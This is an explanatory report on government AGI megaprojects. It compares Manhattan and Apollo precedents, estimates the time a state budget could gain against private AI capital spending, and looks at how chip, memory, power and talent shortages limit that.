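# Government Megaprojects and State Mobilization: How Much Earlier Could They Bring AGI?

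## What is a government AGI megaproject, and what are the precedents?

A government AGI megaproject is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that a state starts, directs and largely pays for. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary and some proposals require more. American advocates usually model such a project on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Private companies lead the field today, so how much sooner a government could bring about AGI depends on what it would add to their work.

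### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company or public body, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Training a model means passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

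Developers use many kinds of chips, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would match their arithmetic speed. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a numerical precision common in training, and Berg and Ho assume that chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed during a training run. At that rate, training GPT-4 would take one H100 nearly 1,700 years, or 10,000 H100s two months.

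Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses "superintelligence" to mean AI systems much smarter than humans in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the essay series that brought the idea of a national AGI project to a wide audience. The US executive branch now uses the term for AI in general, so a federal "Super Intelligence" program may have nothing to do with AGI. In his order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Section 3 of the order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, and calls for the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The White House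 applied the label the same week to America.gov, a portal that answers questions about government services, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

### Four degrees of state involvement

State involvement is lightest when the government uses purchases or grants to pay for AI services, research or computer time, and the recipients decide what to build. A state can also help private builders by lending them money, guaranteeing their loans, opening public land to data centers or speeding up permits, while the firms still own the plant and make the decisions. It takes more control when it directs private resources, by telling suppliers whose orders to fill first or by gathering chips held by several companies and putting them to one use. State involvement is greatest when the government owns and runs the project.

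Real programs mix these degrees. The Manhattan Project is at the far end, but its contractors did most of its purchasing, under Army supervision. The degrees differ in who chooses the goal and who can overrule a firm that would rather do something else.

Officials and commentators use the name "Manhattan Project" loosely, often for programs that involve only government purchases, grants or assistance. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). His department's Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to science, has also been compared to the Manhattan Project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* treats Stargate, a data-center venture that OpenAI and its partners finance privately, as a step toward a Manhattan Project for AGI. Berg and Ho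 use a stricter definition, which research grants and loan guarantees fall far short of. They describe a national project that the US government initiates, that combines private AI resources such as chips, and whose spending on compute reaches a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

### The Manhattan Project

The American bomb effort began slowly. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt led to little more than an advisory committee, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and Leo Szilard believed that the government's slowness delayed the project by at least a year, as Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness*. The effort sped up after Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval in January 1942, and the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to manage the work, according to the Congressional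 Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942, when there were four candidate processes for making bomb fuel. A history from OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, describes how he insisted on choosing by the end of the year whichever promised a bomb soonest, and pushed scientists from the laboratory into production faster than their usual caution would have allowed. On December 28, 1942, Roosevelt authorized several full-scale plants at once, including one for plutonium and two for separating uranium by different methods. His science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had given him a report that itemized $0.5 billion of the eventual cost and said bombs were possible in the first half of 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The first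 test came within weeks of that period, in July 1945, but the final cost of $2.2 billion was about fifteen times an early estimate of $148 million. Part of that money went to building rival processes in parallel, because the government did not wait to learn which would work.

Congress barely constrained any of this. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank check in February 1944 without knowing what the project was.

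Money alone would not have been enough for the Manhattan Project, because the war economy was short of steel, copper and machine tools. The War Production Board rationed factory output through priority ratings, and manufacturers had to fill orders in the sequence the ratings dictated. According to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the project's standing rating was AA-3 in July 1942, which officials kept on a par with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. It rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944. The District gained a more important power on September 26, 1942, when it received authority to assign the top rating, AAA, to individual orders that were stuck. According to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that descends from the project, Groves had written the letter of consent himself a week earlier, presented it to Donald Nelson, the reluctant head of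 the War Production Board, and told him that he would otherwise go to the president. Hundreds of special directives followed, moving the District's orders up factory schedules. The official history claims of this priority that "without it, the project could not have succeeded". The District was assessing its own project, but the record of shortages makes the claim plausible.

### Apollo

Apollo was a civilian program with a longer schedule. Congress funded it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human in space, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. The program made six landings and ran until 1973. NASA built three new installations for it, including what are now the Johnson Space Center in Houston and the Kennedy Space Center at Cape Canaveral, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

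Peacetime projects also needed priority. NASA asked for the government's highest priority rating, known as DX or "brickbat", for Mercury, its first human spaceflight program, but the Pentagon hesitated. According to the NASA history *Brickbat Priority*, this delayed overtime money and preferential access to scarce materials until well into 1959. Kennedy later gave Apollo the highest priority. His national security adviser put the decision in writing in Bundy (1962), *Assignment of Highest National Priority to the APOLLO Manned Lunar Landing Program*, a memorandum that the National Archives date to April 11, 1962.

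Kennedy also ran into a limit on how fast NASA could grow. Its budget went from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion for fiscal 1962 and then to $3.7 billion for 1963. When Kennedy suggested spending still more to land earlier, NASA's top three officials opposed it. One of them, Robert Seamans, recalled in an account on the NASA Office of Logic Design site that they expected Congress to balk and doubted that the agency could absorb further growth efficiently.

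Histories commonly put the peak workforce at about 130,000 for the Manhattan Project and about 400,000 for Apollo, most of them on contractors' payrolls.

### What they cost

The Congressional Research Service compared the two programs with a less famous one, the federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil shock. Costs are in 2008 dollars.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
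|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Average per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Share of federal outlays, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Inflation-adjusted dollars make the Manhattan Project and Apollo look small because the economy was smaller then. Shares of GDP better measure national effort, and Berg and Ho use them to set the scale for an AI project. They put peak spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy, and the Apollo-era peak at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion.

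The 0.8 percent figure covers all of NASA, while the Congressional Research Service puts Apollo alone at 0.4 percent of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project. By the Service's figures, Apollo took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, the peak year, which would put all of NASA closer to 0.6 percent than 0.8. An "Apollo-scale" AI budget can therefore mean anything from about $122 billion to $244 billion a year, depending on whether it is based on the Service's figure for Apollo or the 0.8 percent figure for NASA.

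### One customer

The Army was the only buyer of the Manhattan Project's atomic bombs and NASA the only buyer of Apollo's Moon landings, so neither project's success depended on price or market adoption. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* gave this as their main objection to using the two as models for energy policy. The energy program had to satisfy private buyers, and its goals of diverse supplies, commercial viability and a cleaner environment conflicted. It spent more than either of the other two, and most observers judge it less successful. One of its best-known ventures, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

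AI has private customers, as energy does, but unlike the bomb it also has large private funders. The New Atlantis notes that a Manhattan-sized budget, about $100 billion a year by Aschenbrenner's estimate, roughly equals the yearly commitment to Stargate alone. No American company would have built a bomb by 1945 without government funding, so all of the Manhattan Project's progress counts as acceleration. In AI, most of the money would be there without the government. A national project would speed up AI only by adding resources or using the same resources better, and some of its spending would replace what companies had already planned to spend.

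The goal is also harder to define. A test in the New Mexico desert showed that the bomb worked, but no comparable test exists for AGI. Without one, the managers of an AGI project could not say when they had finished, which makes the project more like the energy program than Apollo in this respect.

### How the idea reached AI policy

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence before Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might secure such an effort. His chapter "The Project" is mainly a forecast. He expects the government to stay passive until the evidence becomes frightening and then to move all at once, as it did in March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of dismissing Covid. He predicts that some form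 of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure location and Congress approving trillions of dollars for chips and power.

He thinks the project could take forms other than nationalization. The government could work with AI companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or cloud companies and AI developers could agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts in a joint venture. In the terms above, either would be a state directing private resources.

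The case for a government project rests mostly on security. Aschenbrenner argues that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese intelligence, and that this alone would justify state involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* agrees that they cannot, and says China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a military arsenal, that competing firms will cut corners on safety when the pressure is greatest, and that only a government can organize allies and stop the technology from spreading to hostile states. He discusses speed mostly in connection with the race against China, for which he wants to "use every GPU we can find". Many of his other proposals, such as extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work in sealed rooms, would plausibly slow researchers down,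 so a reader could accept his whole case and still doubt that the project would bring AGI sooner.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, disputes the analogy between AGI and the atomic bomb. If AGI were a single dangerous object, like a bomb, the state might need to control everything that goes into making it. But if it is closer to a general input used in thousands of products, governments can keep the military applications secret without owning the industry, as they do with most military technologies. One of Aschenbrenner's own examples offers some support for this. He points out that Boeing built the B-29 bomber in partnership with the military, in a program that cost more than the atomic bomb, and went on to sell civilian jets.

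On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the proposal the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. It defined AGI by two different standards, as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

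The measures they listed were modest compared with the name. Congress would authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, with funding to match, and the secretary of defense would give AI-related goods a DX rating, the top priority that Apollo once had. The government would therefore act mainly as a buyer, with a limited power to direct suppliers. The recommendation specifies no sum or deadline, and it does not call for developers to merge or share their chips.

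The commissioners based their case on rivalry with China. One of them, Jacob Helberg, argued that countries quick to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power, and the report describes the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The report is less alarming about AI itself, describing the United States as ahead in most of the inputs it considers and China as advancing rapidly. That supports keeping a lead, but it is weak evidence that only a crash program would keep it. Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still making the case in an interview with Axios (2025) the following February.

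### Counting the years gained

Claims that a government could "speed up AI" need a common unit. Suppose that compute grows g-fold every year without the state, and that some government action multiplies it by k. The larger amount would have arrived anyway after T years of ordinary growth, where gᵀ = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the years gained:

T = ln k / ln g

If compute grows fivefold a year and the state doubles the amount available, T = ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or a little over five months. Berg and Ho also give their main estimate as time gained, and say a national project could put compute scaling about two years ahead of schedule.

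| Compute multiplied by (k) | Growth of 3× a year | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 years | 0.07 years | 0.06 years |
| 2 | 0.63 years | 0.50 years | 0.43 years |
| 5 | 1.46 years | 1.16 years | 1.00 years |
| 10 | 2.10 years | 1.66 years | 1.43 years |

A ten percent addition could cost many billions of dollars and gains about a month or less. The faster private compute grows, the less time any given multiple gains. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, a government doubling of compute would gain a full year instead of five months. The multiple must count only net additions, because chips that the government takes from a company's existing order do not raise the total, though they may raise what the largest single project can use.

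This formula measures how much earlier a level of compute arrives. It does not give the date of AGI, because nobody knows how much compute AGI requires or whether compute is the bottleneck. Progress also depends on algorithms. If better algorithms made each FLOP three times as productive every year, regardless of the number of chips, overall progress would be fifteenfold a year instead of fivefold, and doubling the chips would gain ln 2 / ln 15 of a year, or about three months. The gain could be larger, since researchers with more chips can run more experiments and may find better algorithms sooner.

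It could also be smaller, because some steps have to happen in order. Before a very large training run, developers test their methods at intermediate scales and fix what breaks, and extra chips only partly shorten this process. Berg and Ho suspect this is one reason GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took longer to train and needed far more human effort than the company had expected.

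## How large must a state budget be to matter next to private capital?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. An Apollo-sized AI project, at $244 billion a year, would equal about a third of that total, and a Manhattan-sized one, at $122 billion, about a sixth. The four companies' planned spending is about 2.4 percent of 2025 GDP, the baseline Berg and Ho use for their budgets. That is three times the peak share they give for NASA in the Apollo years.

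### Private spending in 2026 and 2027

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists planned capital spending, as of October, of about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The four companies' combined plans totaled a little over $640 billion in January and about $725 billion after first-quarter earnings. Microsoft has since cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-center capacity late. But its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand exceeds supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

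In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion by Fitzgerald's count, 84 percent more than a year earlier. (The *Financial Times* counts $207 billion. Almost all of the difference is at Amazon, where Fitzgerald includes finance leases.) At that pace, a year of Apollo-sized funding would cover the four companies' spending for about fifteen weeks.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a trillion dollars. Moody's expects the four plus Oracle and CoreWeave to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and possibly over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The research firm TrendForce forecasts $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 for the four, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent,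 Alibaba and Baidu, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. SpaceX, which now includes an AI developer, may spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. At that level, SpaceX alone would outspend an Apollo-sized project.

Chip sales are a second measure of private spending, and one more specific to AI. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. In July 2025, Berg and Ho projected that American spending on AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year over the following years, close to their Apollo-sized budget. American buyers would now reach that level if they accounted for a little over half of Nvidia's data center sales.

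### Adding to everyone's spending

If the government spends $244 billion on the same mix of chips and buildings as the companies, and prices do not change, total spending rises from $730 billion, the middle of the companies' range, to $974 billion, a multiple of 1.33. If compute grows fivefold a year, the time gained is ln 1.33 / ln 5, or about 0.18 years (roughly nine weeks). A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would gain about five weeks.

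The same public budget gains less time as private spending grows:

| Private spending to which the state adds $244 billion | Multiple | Months gained at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| About $250 billion (the four companies, 2024) | 1.98 | 5.1 |
| $730 billion (the four companies, 2026) | 1.33 | 2.1 |
| $957 billion (TrendForce's nine companies, 2026) | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| $1.5 trillion (TrendForce's nine companies, 2027) | 1.16 | 1.1 |

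In 2024 an Apollo-sized program would have doubled what the four companies spent.

By the same formula, a state that wants to gain T years on private spending of P dollars must add P × (gᵀ − 1) dollars. With P at $730 billion and fivefold annual growth (g = 5), gaining half a year costs about $900 billion and gaining a full year about $2.9 trillion, close to a tenth of American GDP.

But fivefold growth is probably too fast for this purpose. It describes the largest training runs, which have grown partly because developers devote more of their chips to them and run them for longer. Total purchases of compute grow more slowly. If spending rises 84 percent a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much arithmetic as the year before, as Berg and Ho assume, purchased compute grows about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, spending $244 billion would gain about four months, and gaining a full year would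 cost about $1 trillion.

Most of the $730 billion is related to AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, but some has little to do with it. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud unit accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in the third quarter. If AI took three-quarters of the four companies' capex, the gain from an Apollo-sized budget at fivefold growth would rise from 0.18 to 0.23 years. Counting chips already in service would lower the estimate, because a year of state purchases adds a smaller percentage to the total stock of chips than to that year's purchases.

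### Giving the money to one project

A state budget of $244 billion would add a third to the industry's spending. That is more than any of the four companies will spend in 2026, and a national project would not have to spend any of it on warehouses or on serving cloud customers. It could therefore give one organization more computing power for training and research than any company now has.

SpaceX estimated that $40 billion would pay for roughly 360,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, installed in racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*. That is about $111,000 a chip. At that price, an Apollo-sized project could buy almost 1.8 million Rubins in a year if hardware takes 80 percent of its budget, the share Berg and Ho use. By comparison, SpaceX's AI business could have about 1.44 million Nvidia chips, most of them older, if it carries out all its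 plans for 2026.

Giving this money to a developer with a fleet of that size would more than double the fleet. If the developer's largest cluster grew in proportion, a doubling would gain 0.43 years at fivefold annual growth, more than twice the gain from spreading the money across the industry. A new agency starting with no chips would at first only match the existing leader, unless it put a larger share of its chips in one place. Berg and Ho's estimate of about two years assumes extreme concentration, with three years of Apollo-sized purchases going into a single 100-day training run.

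Concentrating compute in one project speeds up AGI only if the largest project sets the pace. If progress comes mainly from many teams running many experiments, the proportional increase in the whole industry's compute is a better predictor of the gain, which is closer to two months.

### What states have actually committed

No government has announced public AI spending on this scale. The headline figures are hard to compare because they mix money legislatures have approved with requests, pledges, multi-year totals, and private investments that politicians announced.

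The Pentagon has made the largest requests. It asked for $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for what it calls the AI Arsenal, a plan for government-owned supercomputers and secure data centers (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). It also asked for nearly $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started with $225 million, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. That group buys drones and AI-enabled weapons, so little of its money would bring AGI closer.

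Both sums are requests. The wider defense budget proposal combined ordinary annual appropriations with money that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *DEFENSE, 2027* already moves nearly $69 billion of the proposal, for many purposes, from one-time money into annual funds, which the committee considers more predictable. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that money is the weak point of the department's AI plans.

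The annual sums are harder to determine for Europe and China. The European Commission announced a €200 billion InvestAI plan in February 2025, but about €150 billion of that was to come from private investors. China set up the third phase of its national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, for semiconductors in general. For comparison, the table spreads the European and Chinese public money over five years and the British money over four.

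| Program | Kind of money | Annual size | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-sized US project | Hypothetical | $244 billion | 33% |
| Manhattan-sized US project | Hypothetical | $122 billion | 17% |
| Stargate, $500 billion over four years | Private, announced at the White House | $125 billion | 17% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Request for fiscal 2027 | $55 billion | 7.5% |
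| AI Arsenal | Request for fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | 4% |
| InvestAI, public part | Multi-year pledge | about $12 billion | 1.6% |
| China's chip fund, third phase | Multi-year capital, for all chips | about $10 billion | 1.3% |
| UK AI plan, £2 billion from the 2025 spending review | Multi-year allocation | about $0.7 billion | 0.1% |

The Gulf states do not fit this table well, because they invest mostly through state-owned funds that buy shares in companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was one of Stargate's first investors, so figures that appear to cover only private capital already include some state money.

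The AI Arsenal is the largest of these programs that would buy computing power directly. Its $29.5 billion would buy about 210,000 Rubins at SpaceX's price, with the same 80 percent going to hardware. That would be a large machine for a single user, but less remarkable among private companies. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips, so that contract alone costs over a third of $29.5 billion each year.

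### Does public money replace private money?

The estimates so far assume that companies keep to their spending plans when the government starts spending. If companies cut 50 cents of their own spending for every public dollar, an Apollo-sized budget adds only $122 billion to the total and brings AGI five weeks earlier instead of nine.

Economists have studied this displacement mostly in research and development (R&D), and they disagree. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of studies in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000) and found mixed results. Roughly a third of the studies reported that public money replaced private money. Scott Wallsten found in 2000 that grants from a US program for small businesses displaced the recipients' own research spending dollar for dollar. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found the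 opposite in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, a study of industries and firms in rich countries. Private R&D rose by about 5 percent when defense budgets raised government-funded R&D by 10 percent.

None of this work covers a government buying hundreds of thousands of chips in a market where buyers are already waiting. There the government could displace companies without changing their plans, by taking their place in the queue. Wallsten's result suggests that officials may also pick projects that companies would have paid for anyway. Defense contracts can have the opposite effect if they make a supplier confident enough to build more capacity than it otherwise would. Displacement should be smallest where private funding is missing.

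### When a public dollar would count for more

Private money could become scarcer. Fitzgerald's figures put the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, at $62 billion over the past twelve months, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value in a day after its October results. The six companies that Moody's follows generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June, less than they plan to spend in 2026, so they increasingly depend on borrowing. Moody's analysts warn that higher financing costs could eventually curb the buildout.

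If private capex fell by half, to $365 billion, an Apollo-sized budget would multiply total spending by 1.67. Compute growth would also slow, and if compute were only doubling each year, the state budget would bring AGI almost nine months earlier than the reduced private spending alone. But the government would have replaced only two-thirds of the lost spending, so AGI might still arrive later than on the companies' present plans.

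A slump of that size does not look imminent. Moody's expects demand to hold up in 2027, and the companies have committed to future spending. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September.

Smaller builders are more exposed. In October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, agreed with an investor that debt markets had largely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He also predicted that few of the 200-odd "neoclouds", young firms that rent out AI chips, would survive, though he competes with them and is not neutral. Smaller builders still matter to total spending. Nvidia's data-center customers outside the largest cloud companies, including AI clouds and industrial firms, bought $47.5 billion of equipment in its latest quarter, or 44 percent of its data-center sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion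 as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

A state can support such borrowers without paying for their data centers. If it guarantees $100 billion of loans and expects to lose 10 percent, the expected cost is $10 billion, so each budgeted dollar supports ten times as much spending as a direct purchase would. The guarantee brings AGI earlier only if lenders would have refused the loans and the chips would not otherwise have been made. If Amazon or SpaceX would have bought the same chips, the guarantee changes who owns them but does not increase the total.

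Public money makes the most difference to work that companies will not fund. If no firm will pay for a line of research because it could not sell the results, a government that spends $5 billion on it, just 0.7 percent of the four companies' capex, supplies the whole budget. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb fuel at once, and a government could likewise fund several approaches to AGI, including ones that private developers have neglected. How much time that would gain depends on whether one of those approaches succeeds, which cannot be determined by comparing budgets.

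## Can money buy speed when chips, power and talent are scarce?

In late 2026, a government could not buy as many chips as it wanted at current prices, although the budget comparisons so far assume that it could. Samsung has already sold all the AI memory it plans to make in 2027, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for Nvidia, AMD and Apple, cannot keep up with orders. A large new buyer would push up some prices and take some chips that companies would otherwise have bought, so its money would add less computing power than those comparisons suggest.

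### Wafers, packaging and memory

A factory called a fab makes AI processors on silicon wafers. A packaging plant then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Wafers, packaging and memory can't replace one another. If the industry had enough wafers for 12 million AI chips a year, packaging for 10 million and memory for 9 million, it could finish 9 million. Paying for more wafers would add none, and paying for 20 percent more memory would raise output by only 11 percent, to the 10 million chips that packaging allows.

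In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD moved major AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose estimates the article reports, expected those lines to run at over 100 percent of capacity in the second half of the year. In June TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

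Building new fabs is a slow way to get more chips. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. TSMC is adding four fabs for its 3-nanometer process. The first, in Tainan in southern Taiwan, should begin volume production in the first half of 2027. One in Arizona should follow in the third quarter of that year, slightly earlier than previously scheduled, and a second in Tainan and one in Japan should start in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*.

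Production lines that now make other products can switch to AI chips sooner. TSMC is converting equipment from its older 5-nanometer process, and weak smartphone sales are freeing up wafers. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers on the 3-nanometer lines to AI would allow production of about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips. That is almost 40 percent of what an Apollo-sized budget could buy in a year at SpaceX's price, though each chip would still need packaging and memory. A government could speed up the switch with priority orders, but the switch is already under way. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 percent of 3-nanometer output in 2027, up from just under 60 percent in 2026.

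Washington has less influence over where and how fast TSMC builds than the federal budget suggests. The company credited federal, state and city support when it added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July, bringing the total to $265 billion. But it is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, where American permits and public land make no difference. More land wouldn't speed up construction in Arizona either. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says the company's plots there have room for a decade of expansion, and that building in the United States will do little to ease the chip shortage soon, according to Techzine's *TSMC expects AI chip shortage to persist for years*.

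Packaging may be a better target for public money. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers. TSMC spends 10 to 20 percent of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items, or at most about $13 billion in 2026. A few billion dollars of guaranteed orders for a second supplier would be a large addition at that scale, while the same sum would pay for only part of a leading-edge fab.

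The memory shortage could last longest. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make over 90 percent of the world's DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity as standard DRAM, so making more memory for AI sharply reduces the supply for phones and servers. Samsung expects the gap between demand and supply to be wider in 2027 than in 2026, according to Новини.LIVE's *Samsung предупредила о еще большем дефиците памяти в 2027 году*. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

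Both companies benefit when customers believe the shortage will be long and sign long contracts, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But their profits make the present shortage hard to doubt. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to open. Subsidies have not removed that delay. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, SK Hynix's planned factories are unlikely to ease shortages before late 2027, even though some have money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip plants.

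### Electricity

Power is cheap compared with chips but can take longer to add. Berg and Ho estimate that the cluster for their largest training run would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average consumption. New gas plants of that capacity might cost about $8 billion, or 3 percent of a year's spending on an Apollo-sized project. A government project could pay double to get the plants sooner without much effect on its budget, and so could Amazon or SpaceX.

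The delay is harder to shorten with money. Power plants larger than 3 GW have historically taken around five years to build. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, and even 16 months is usually considered very impressive for such a project. A developer can therefore finish a data center years before a new plant large enough to power it is ready.

Berg and Ho think a government could avoid the wait by claiming electricity that others have arranged. When they wrote in July 2025, utilities and other builders planned to add 8.8 GW of gas capacity in 2027. Unlike a company, the government could put the project's orders first or requisition output from plants near a site such as Abilene, Texas. But much of the new gas capacity was already meant for data centers, so taking it would help one very large training run while leaving other developers' chips without electricity.

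Their figure may also be too low. They list 40 percent utilization among its assumptions. If they scaled the power down by that factor, they left out most of the demand, because a chip running at 40 percent of its rated arithmetic speed still draws most of its rated power. Without the reduction, the cluster would need up to 18.5 GW, over twice the planned gas capacity. That would greatly weaken their conclusion that power would not limit a national project before chips did.

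Wei's account supports the view that chips are the tighter constraint for now. He said in July that TSMC checks the buildings and racks at its customers' data centers to make sure its chips will not sit in storage, and he still described a big gap between chip demand and supply. But late data centers have already held up some of Microsoft's spending, so they could become the tighter constraint. Governments are best placed to reduce the legal delays, by opening federal land, shortening environmental reviews and changing the rules for connecting to the grid. Faster permits would not by themselves increase the supply of gas turbines or large transformers, most of which come from a handful of manufacturers.

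### Researchers and builders

TSMC is building and equipping around 20 fabs at once, instead of the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. It expects to raise employee bonuses by an average of more than 30 percent this year. A state that ordered more fabs would need the same engineers and specialist construction crews. Experience is also hard to move. TSMC puts its newest process in Taiwan first because production has to be near its research staff. When TSMC discussed using Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, insisted that TSMC would have to operate it, according to 张's *台积电法说会*.

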